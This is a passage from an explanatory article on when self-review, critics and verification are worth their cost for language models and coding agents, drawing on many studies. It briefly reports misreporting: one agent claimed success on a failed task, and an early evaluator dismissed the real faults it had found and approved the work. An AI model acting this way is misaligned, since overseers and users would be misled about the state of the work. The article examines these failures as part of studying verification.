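*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that these gains depended on help that a real system wouldn't have. The earlier experiments had used the correct answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so a review could never spoil a correct answer. Without that help, accuracy fell. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two, a loss of 13 correct answers.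 It had started with only 9 wrong answers to fix and 191 correct ones to spoil, so it spoiled more than it fixed, and the review would not have been worth running even if it had been free.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this research and concluded that the problem was finding errors. Models could usually fix a mistake once they had reliable feedback about it, so the weak term was *d*, not *r*. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from outside, such as from running code, or when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale. It also worked on a few tasks whose answers are easy to check piece by piece, such as listing politicians born in New York. Otherwise, the survey found no convincing case where prompting a model to review its best answer improved it. Some apparent successes had started from badly prompted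 first answers.

Later work suggests that models sometimes miss errors they are able to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from the error when it appeared in their own answer. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own answers. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, and reasoning models showed little or no gap.

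However, Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw their own real errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case a fresh copy of the same model would miss them too.

Reasoning models also gain little from an extra review because they have already reviewed their work while answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and measured how much more accurate the answers a verifier accepted were than the solver's answers overall. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families. The newer models gained almost nothing from a separate review of their own answers. In the table above, such a review would count as the second or third check.

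The type of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic, where a proposed solution is often easier to test than to find. It helped less with factual questions, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a blind spot. It had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then verify the answers. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even in a fresh context and without being told which model had made them. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, since 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.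 After five rounds of checking and revision, the models had corrected only 1.5 to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

The check worked better when Jin and colleagues narrowed it to one visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative. It then caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. Whether the check is worth running therefore depends on the proportion of wrong answers and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

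These studies used questions with short answers, mostly without tools, and some of the models are now old. Coding agents can run the code they write, which gives them the outside feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found to be effective. A test that someone else wrote misses different errors than the agent does, but a test the agent writes is less independent. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, it is likely to repeat the mistake in the test's expected result, and the test will pass.

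### How much a second model adds

A separate model's blind spots should differ from the first model's, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they are related or highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

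Using a different model for the second check may work better than using the same model again. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from another model family improved results most, and that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, with 150 planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 errors, and a second such review raised the total to 64. When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85. Neither model found the remaining 65 errors.

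The study is small and probably overstates the mixed pair's advantage. Three runs of the same-model review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison starts from the best of them. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the model that had produced the work. A cheap critic can therefore have a smaller *s* and still not be worth its price, because its *d* is lower.

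Asking for a second review in the same session looks like the worst option. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which used the same material, 26.2% of the findings from a single self-review matched a planted error, compared with 21.0% for a second review that could see the first. The second review also found fewer of the planted errors. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real, unplanted defects, but someone would still have had to read them all.

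### Break-even for a $20 review

Suppose a review of a code change costs $20, close to what some automated reviews cost. If a quarter of changes contain an error, the review finds half of these errors, and developers fix 80% of those it finds, then it prevents an escaped error in one change out of ten. Preventing one escaped error therefore takes an average of ten reviews, or $200, so reviews are worth their price if an escaped error costs more than $200 on average.

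The break-even loss is sensitive to the inputs. If false alarms take up $5 of a developer's time per review, it rises to $250. If the agent has already tested its work and the review prevents an error in only one change out of twenty, the break-even loss rises to $400, even without false alarms.

Whether the review is worth its price depends on the average loss from an escaped error, and a few expensive errors can dominate that average. If nine escaped errors out of ten cost $20 each and the tenth takes down a service at a cost of $5,000, the average is $518. The review is then worth paying for, but a team that judged it by a typical month would probably cancel it.

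### When one party pays and another bears the loss

Deming's rule assumes that the same company pays for both the inspection and the repair. If the department store charged the $0.25 check to one department and the $500 correction to another, the first department would save money by not checking, but the store would lose money.

The same thing can happen with agents. Let *b* be the share of the loss that falls on whoever pays for the check. That party gains from checking only when

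*b* × *p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f*.

For the $20 review, the break-even loss becomes $200 divided by *b*. A company that runs an agent for its customers and bears a tenth of the damage from errors would pay for the review only if an escaped error cost more than $2,000. For errors that cost between $200 and $2,000, the review prevents more damage on average than it costs, but the company has no financial reason to run it because most of the damage falls on others.

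If the provider chooses how much an agent checks its work and the customer pays for the tokens, the provider may run checks that cost the customer more than they save.

In principle, the customer and the company can fix this by agreement. If an error costs $1,000, the review prevents an expected loss of $100 per change, $90 of it to the customer and $10 to the company. The review costs the company $20, so running it leaves the company $10 worse off, and any payment from the customer between $10 and $90 would leave both better off. But the customer has to be able to tell whether the review was done, and done well, and an agent's own report is weak evidence of that.

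## What added checking buys in coding agents

To apply the break-even rule, a team needs to know how many errors a check prevents. It can measure this most directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without the check. Zhang and colleagues did this for their 17 designs, using 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work such as configuring a web server, and about 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They planned three attempts at each task for every model and design. Without added checking, the agents succeeded in 55.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

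### Instructions, reminders, gates and critics

The table gives the range of average results for each kind of added check. Accuracy is in percentage points above or below the baseline, and a cost of 1.10 means the run cost 10% more than one without the added check.

| Added check | Terminal-Bench accuracy | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench accuracy | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
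| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Gate that asks for a recheck, early version | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Gates that reject the work | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Review by a critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The initial instruction was for agents to run the finished work instead of just re-reading it. It worked better in the harness's standing instructions than in the user's request, where it slightly lowered accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Agents didn't write more or take more rounds on average in either case, so the instruction may have changed what they checked more than how much they checked.

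Reminders affected how often agents checked their work more than they affected accuracy. After a reminder phrased as a message from the user, agents ran a recognized check within two rounds in 58 to 72% of cases. In the ordinary runs described earlier, they checked at most 13.6% of edits before making the next one. The two measures aren't identical, but the increase is clearly large. With reminders, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and fell by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. Agents also wrote 14 to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because an agent that finds a fault early has less to undo.

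Four of the five gates that prompted agents to check their work helped little, changing scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. The fifth, shown in the table, did better. It also interrupted agents that were still working after 80% of their time limit, which left more time for repairs. Gates that rejected the work outright produced the largest gains but raised costs by half to three quarters.

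Critics improved results at least as much as the best gates and cost much less. A rejection gate sends every agent back to work at the agent's own token prices, but with a critic, which is cheaper to run, the agent resumes only if the critic objects. In terms of the break-even rule, a rejection gate adds the cost of a false alarm to every correct piece of work. Giving the critic a full record of the agent's actions raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43% and did not consistently improve results.

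In one task, a critic caught a mistake that the agent had missed. The agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. In an ordinary run, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 39 tests of its own but failed the benchmark's test because its pattern missed dates that came before the address. In a run with a critic, the agent made the same mistake. The critic tried a line with the date first and reported that the pattern didn't match. The agent then corrected the pattern and passed the benchmark's test.

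A recheck can also do damage. Kimi-K2.7-Code's failure on the web-publishing task, mentioned earlier, began after 82 rounds, when the agent had already tested the full workflow. After the gate prompted a recheck, the agent ran tests for another 48 rounds and then reported success.

### How far the averages can be trusted

Results vary so much between models that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them. One critic design, which compared the agent's changes with the task's requirements, raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy by 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench but not at all on SWE-bench Verified. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, the same design lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and raised it by 17.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

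Some of this is probably luck. By a rough calculation, with about 90 attempts per model and design, chance could move a single model's score by five points and the seven-model average by about two. The critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are much larger than that, but the differences between the four critic designs are too small to rank them with confidence.

The researchers also chose tasks of mixed difficulty and adjusted the SWE-bench set to include some tasks that left room for improvement, so gains on the full benchmarks would probably be smaller. None of the seven coding models is among the strongest now available, and stronger models may make fewer of the mistakes a cheap critic can catch.

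Zhang and colleagues also tested the designs on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared results with and without the added check, without knowing which was which. For critics, the share of comparisons won was on average 13.2 to 23.8 points higher than the share lost. For the instruction, reminder and gate that the raters judged, the difference was between −3.2 and 2.7 points. Much of the critics' average advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which gained 71 to 92 points. Without that model, the advantage falls to roughly 4 to 13 points.

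### What further rounds of review add

An accuracy-cost curve plots the share of tasks solved against the money or tokens spent. Zhang and colleagues measured one for review on Terminal-Bench. They increased the amount of review either by adding rounds, with repairs in between, or by having several critics review the same work at once. The baseline for this design was 56.8% of tasks solved.

| Review | Accuracy | Critic tokens per attempt | Total cost per attempt |
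|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | 38,200 | $0.47 |
| Two critics at once | 64.4% | 69,700 | $0.60 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | 79,500 | $0.61 |
| Four critics at once | 65.8% | | $0.62 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | | $0.77 |

The first round of review added 5.9 points for 38,200 critic tokens, or about 1.5 points per 10,000 tokens. The second round added 2.9 points for another 41,300 tokens, or 0.7 points per 10,000. The third and fourth rounds together added only half a point, which could easily be chance.

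A second round for 100 attempts costs $14 and produces about three more correct results, so it is worth paying for if a correct result is worth more than about $5. Two further rounds cost $16 and add half a correct result, which raises the threshold to $32, or about 27 minutes of a developer's time at the $72 an hour used earlier. Even these later rounds may therefore be worth paying for in professional work, if the half-point gain is real.

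The gain halved from the first round to the second, as in the earlier example of a checker that finds half of the detectable errors each round. If it had kept halving, rounds three and four would together have added 2.2 points. Before any review, 43.2% of attempts failed. Four rounds cut that by a net 9.3 points, only a little more than a fifth of the failures. The rest were errors that the critic missed or the agent couldn't repair.

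The critics account for little of the added cost. Four rounds and four simultaneous critics both used about $0.14 in critic tokens, but the agent's own tokens cost $0.63 with four rounds and $0.48 with four simultaneous critics. The agent had to resume work with its whole history after each round, whereas the simultaneous critics gave it all their findings at once. Using simultaneous critics was therefore 19% cheaper overall, with nearly the same accuracy. The average again combines opposite results across models, as a second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

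Studies of repair loops, in which a model repeatedly revises code that has failed a check, also found that the first few attempts bring most of the gain. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) measured the gain from each repair on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The first repair helped most for all seven models, adding between 2.4 and 9.8 points, and repairs after the second added little. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) compared several repair tools and found that most of the achievable gains came in the first three to four steps. How a tool validated the code and what feedback it gave mattered more than which model it used.

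A loop that runs until the model finds nothing wrong may not stop when it should. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had models repeatedly search the same code for bugs and fix them, and the models sometimes fell into cycles of fixing bugs that did not exist. These cycles were more common when the model made small edits than when it rewrote the whole file. A pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with buggy code appeared for imaginary bugs as well as real ones. A model in such a cycle apparently represents the code as broken, so asking it whether it has finished is unlikely to help.

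In long reviews, models can also lose track of what they have found. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on code reviews lasting up to ten rounds, and most became less accurate with more rounds. One error was to stop mentioning a defect that nobody had fixed. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that even a second round made reviews worse, and recommends spending any additional budget on independent reviews in parallel. Zhang and colleagues' agents did gain from a second round on Terminal-Bench, but they repaired their work between rounds, so the second review covered new work.

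Much larger budgets can raise accuracy further. The system in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes 16 attempts at a task, passes summaries of the four most promising to 16 new attempts, and selects one of the new attempts. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and solved some tasks that all of the first 16 attempts had failed. These gains of 12.2 and 6.7 points required 32 attempts per task, plus the inference needed to compare them. Zhang and colleagues' best critic designs gained 9.5 and 6.6 points while adding at most a quarter to the inference cost of a single attempt. The comparison is rough because the models, task sets and harnesses differ.

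### Choosing which steps to check

A harness can check an agent's individual decisions before the agent acts on them. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposes. The agent carries out the action unless its score falls below a threshold, in which case the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses one.

| Agent and check | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
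|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, no check | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, selected steps | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, every step, checking itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, no check | 0% | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, selected steps | 3.6% | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, every step, checking itself | 100% | 72.7% | 3.99 |

Checking every step more than tripled the cost and gained essentially nothing. It did shorten runs by 17% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% for DeepSeek V4-Flash, because the agents took fewer wrong turns or reached a stopping point sooner. But at the prices Zou and colleagues assumed, runs would have to be 66% shorter for the savings to cover the cost of an agent checking its own steps.

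More checking could also reduce the share of tasks solved. On a subset of 202 tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.5% without a check. One version of the small model raised this to 72.3% when it checked fewer than 1% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it checked all of them. It had been trained on clearly different actions from strong and weak models, whereas an agent's own alternatives are often nearly the same. Zou and colleagues suggest that this left it poorly prepared to choose between them. Results were worst when the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that they had to be diverse. Its success rate was then 5 to 6 percentage points lower than with no check, apparently because producing alternatives disrupted its normal way of working.

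The best steps to check may be the last ones. In a preliminary experiment, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the baseline cost when the harness checked only the closeout phase, about 4% of steps. When the harness checked every step, the agent solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the baseline cost. Checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, slightly below the baseline. A single check costs the most near the end of a run, but few steps remain to check, and an error in one of them is likely to reach the user.

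These differences are small, though. The gain of 1.7 points is about nine tasks out of 500, and repeated runs of the unchecked agent had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The preliminary results come from one run each, so they can't establish which phase is best. Zou and colleagues also counted the small model as free because it ran on their own machines, and used some of the test tasks to set the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7. The DeepSeek result is cleaner, since they did not tune the threshold for that agent. The experiment does show convincingly that tripling the budget for checks can fail to improve results if the checks go to the wrong steps.

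### What a larger review budget finds

A reviewer can use more compute on each review as well as review more often. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied the inference budget of OpenAI's code reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious issues in the code with a small fraction of the tokens used to write it. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

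However, the known issues were ones that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out most of the errors that this kind of reviewer misses. It also does not count new discoveries, where a larger budget might have helped most. Reducing the budget hurt performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people, so low-budget reviews may be least adequate for an agent's own work.

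In deployment, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. To decide whether a finding should be reported, they weigh the expected savings against the damage from a false alarm and the time a person needs to verify the finding. Verification takes time even when the finding is correct, so that time should be counted for any review that ends with a person.

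Spending more on a review does not reliably make it better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents 265 code changes that each introduced a security flaw.

| Model | Flaws found | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |

Grok 4.6 found 11 more flaws than Claude Opus 5.5 at about seven times the price, or roughly $66 for each additional flaw. That is a low price for finding a security flaw in a widely used product. GLM 5.3 cost even more and found only two more flaws than Opus 5.5. Together, the agents in the study found 91.3% of the flaws, so adding a different reviewer may be a better use of money than choosing the most expensive one.

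Review agents might find more bugs if they spent more of their budget running code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), they opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. In most of the misses, then, they had opened the right file but misjudged the code. They ran code in only about 8% of their turns. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. Running the code would have provided evidence that didn't depend on the author's account.

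### Checking a whole application

Benchmark tasks are shorter than some of the work people now give to agents. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an attempt to build complete applications from a prompt of one or two sentences. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to create a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in a harness with a planner that wrote the specification, a builder, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would.

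The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The three-agent harness took six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much. Both programs looked plausible at first, but the game in the single agent's version did not respond to input. The code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The three-agent harness's version had some flaws, including a wall too high to jump over, but Rajasekaran could play the game.

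Checking can't be credited with the whole difference, because the planner had also expanded the prompt into a specification with 16 features, including music, animation and an AI level designer, which the single agent never attempted. Much of the extra money therefore went toward a larger product. The builder also worked on one feature at a time and agreed with the evaluator in advance on what would count as finished. Any of these differences could have helped. The comparison also rests on one run of each setup, judged by the person who designed the harness.

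The evaluator caught real faults. It tested 27 criteria for the level editor alone and sent the work back if any score fell below a fixed minimum. But the $200 doesn't include the effort it took to get the evaluator to do this. In early runs, it identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs, find the judgments he disagreed with, and rewrite its instructions several times.

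When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he simplified the harness. The builder no longer worked feature by feature, and the evaluator inspected the application only after a complete build. The evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, as the break-even rule predicts, but it still helped on work near the limit of the model's ability. In a four-hour run that produced a music program for $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record.

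Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether newer models need critics less. On Terminal-Bench, critics raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 6.7 to 13.3 points and that of its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, by 10.7 to 19.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the newer model generally gained more.

Sometimes the money is better spent on preventing errors than on checking for them. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) found that most programs that failed on their first run failed because of weak reasoning. A stronger model or a higher effort level could prevent those failures, but a checking tool would not have caught most of them. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies effort and checking separately.

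More rounds of checking are less certain to improve work whose quality is a matter of taste. Rajasekaran also had an evaluator critique website designs over 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours. The evaluator's scores rose and then leveled off, and he regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the final one. Extra rounds can therefore add cost and leave a worse result, unless the harness keeps earlier versions and has a reliable way to choose among them.

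## Dividing a fixed budget between producing answers and checking them

Instead of checking its answer, an agent could use the same tokens to think for longer before answering, or to make several attempts and keep the most common result. A check can therefore improve accuracy and still be a poor use of tokens. The break-even rule doesn't account for this, because it compares a check only with doing nothing.

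Most experiments that hold the budget fixed use mathematics problems and other questions with short answers, which make it easy to compare checking with a majority vote. In a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Two patches for the same bug are rarely identical, so a coding agent can't simply count votes, and the results below apply only loosely to coding.

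### Counting solutions and verifications in the same units

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured both uses of compute on one scale. A model writes *S* solutions to a problem and then *V* verifications of each solution. In each verification, it works through the solution step by step and ends with a yes or no. The system picks the solution with the best average verdict. If a verification is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

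*C* = *S* × (1 + λ*V*).

Voting is the case where *V* is zero. If verifications are as long as solutions (λ = 1), a system with a budget of 64 could vote over 64 solutions, verify 32 solutions once each, or verify 8 solutions seven times each.

Earlier studies had compared voting and verification at the same number of solutions, which made verification seem to need less compute than it does. Singhi and colleagues repeated that comparison on a set of competition problems called MATH, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they had trained to verify. Verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution was verified 32 times, and each verification was about twice as long as the solution, so a verified solution took about 65 times as much compute as an unverified one. Overall, verification used about 16 times as much compute as voting. When the researchers compared all their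 combinations at equal compute, verification needed 8 times as much compute as voting to first match it.

| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain shown | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost 100% |
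| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Verification eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes only confirm it, whereas a verifier can pick out a right answer that appeared once. The gain from verification was therefore largest on hard problems, such as those in AIME, a more difficult mathematics contest.

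Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a budget *C* as it grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to *C*^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution in proportion to *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each one about 2.5 times as often. The number of solutions also grew faster than the number of verifications per solution for two other models, with exponents of 0.75 and 0.32 for one and 0.69 and 0.43 for the other.

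Verification can still take most of the budget. With λ = 2, four verifications per solution take eight ninths of the tokens, and that share rises as *V* grows.

### Whether newer models change the result

QwQ-32B, the only model in the table that reasons at length before answering, needed the smallest multiples, but voting still did better at low budgets. Better verifiers should let checking overtake voting at a smaller budget, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to verify needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model when only prompted to. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the multiples are probably out of date, though the method of counting compute may still apply.

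A more recent test was inconclusive. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used open-weight models and a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one verified answer used as many output tokens as about 8 votes. Counting input tokens as well, it used as many as about 19 votes. When voting and verification answered the same share of questions, the data did not establish that either was more accurate or that they were equally accurate.

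The gap between 8 and 19 votes matters for agents because their work can be tens of thousands of tokens long. A verifier has to read that work, but Singhi and colleagues' formula counts only the text a model writes.

Another way to reduce the compute used for checking is to use a discriminative verifier, which reads a solution and returns only a score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that writing *N* solutions and having a model write *M* verifications of each produces *N* × (1 + *M*) long texts, or 144 for 16 solutions and 8 verifications each. With a discriminative verifier, the model writes only the 16 solutions.

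### The smallest budget that leaves room for a check

A check has a fixed overhead, because the model has to read instructions and evidence before it can find any errors. If the budget is very small, this overhead can leave too little for producing the answer.

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, looked for the point at which extra structure becomes worthwhile. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 financial questions that each took several steps of arithmetic. One system made a single call to the model. The other planned what evidence to look for, wrote an answer and ran a checker over it. Without access to the correct answer, the checker tested whether the cited figures existed, the arithmetic worked, and the units and dates matched. The study used 14 budgets between 250 and 42,000 tokens, counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token to reflect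 its price.

Neither system could answer any questions with 500 tokens or fewer. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of questions right and the system with planning and checking got 0.1%, because the plan used up the budget before the model could write an answer. At 1,500 tokens, the system with planning and checking led by 24% to 20.6%. Its lead stayed between 3 and 5 percentage points at every higher budget, and at the highest budget the scores were about 44% and 40%.

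The experiment shows clearly that overhead can ruin a system on a tight budget, but it is weaker evidence about checking. At 1,500 tokens, the larger system could write only one answer, so its checker could reject a wrong answer but not replace it. Its lead at that budget must have come from planning. The system also averaged two model calls, one for the plan and one for the answer, so the checker apparently used no tokens. At 3,000 tokens the system could repair answers, yet its lead hardly grew. The single call was limited to 256 output tokens at every budget, so it could use a larger budget to read more evidence but not to think longer or try again.

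The threshold of 1,500 tokens applies to short questions. An agent late in a long run would need far more tokens, because it rereads its whole history before checking anything.

### Repeating whole runs in tool-using agents

When an agent with tools makes another attempt, it has to search again and re-read another growing history. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares several ways of spending extra tokens on such an agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmarks include HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles; FEVER, which involves judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that need little tool use. The table shows the accuracy of a single run, then each method's gain in percentage points and its token use relative to a single run.

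| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| One review of the finished run | +0.9 for 1.35× | +1.5 for 1.71× | +10.2 for 1.28× |
| Three runs and a vote | +6.1 for 3.04× | +1.1 for 3.07× | +3.5 for 3.07× |
| Three runs, combined by the model | +4.4 for 3.86× | +4.5 for 4.29× | +12.0 for 3.75× |
| Up to seven runs with critiques | +7.7 for 5.08× | +16.2 for 5.34× | +9.0 for 1.53× |

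A single review used tokens much more efficiently in mathematics than elsewhere. It took about 10,000 tokens per additional correct answer on GSM8K and about 360,000 on HotPotQA, where the gain was small enough to be chance. The reviewer could reread the record of the run but could not search again, so it could fix an arithmetic mistake but not an answer that was wrong because the agent never found the right article. Three separate runs often retrieved similar evidence and repeated the same mistake.

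The GSM8K gains may also be unusually large because the single run was weak. GPT-4 had scored 95.5% on a sample of the same problems in 2023, so the agent format may have introduced some of the mistakes that the review corrected.

The last row is too favorable because the agent stopped retrying as soon as its answer matched the correct one, the same flaw Huang and colleagues found in early studies of self-correction. A real agent would use more tokens and score lower. Simhadri also calculated the budgets after the runs had finished, so the study doesn't show how an agent behaves when it has a limit.

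### Checking only uncertain answers

If most answers are right, a system can save money by checking only the doubtful ones. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, built a system that does this with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model:

1. The model attempts the problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens.
2. A gate, which is a small classifier, estimates the chance that a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It uses the problem, the attempt and simple facts about the attempt, such as whether it reached the token limit.
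3. If the estimate is below a fixed threshold, the system returns the first answer.
4. Otherwise, the same model devises at least two checks for that particular answer, such as substituting it into the original equation. It has instructions to change the answer only if a check fails.

To train the gate, Dip and colleagues ran the check on attempts at 2,000 mathematics problems and recorded where it helped. They then tested the system on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on GSM8K without further training. They also tried checking every answer on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

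| Test and policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, no check | 59.0% | 4,313 | |
| MATH500, check everything | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500, check 48.2% | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH500, longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | |
| GSM8K, no check | 93.4% | 1,180 | |
| GSM8K, check everything | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
| GSM8K, check 3.0% | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
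| GSM8K, longer first attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | |
| CommonsenseQA, no check | 76.5% | 2,234 | |
| CommonsenseQA, check everything | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |

Selective checking was at least as accurate as checking everything and used fewer tokens. But doubling the token limit on the first attempt did as well as selective checking on both mathematics tests with fewer tokens still, 28% fewer on MATH500. On GSM8K, the higher limit used slightly fewer tokens than the lower one, because fewer attempts reached the limit and needed an extra call to produce an answer.

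Much of the check's benefit therefore came from finishing work that the model had not had room to finish. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 first attempts hit the limit, and checking raised the number of right answers among them from 6 to 20. Checking lost about as many right answers among the attempts that had finished normally, so checking everything left accuracy unchanged. A gate that used only simple facts about the attempt did almost as well as one that used a language model.

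Dip and colleagues recommend setting the budget for the first attempt properly before adding checks. This seems right for agents too, although a longer first attempt can't replace a test that provides new evidence.

A gate can also limit checking to certain steps within a solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that a system that verified every intermediate step on MATH-500 made 64 verifier calls and solved 45.0% of problems, while a selective version made 54 calls and solved 51.8%. This resembles the result for coding agents, where checking a few chosen steps did better than checking them all.

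### When a check makes a right answer wrong

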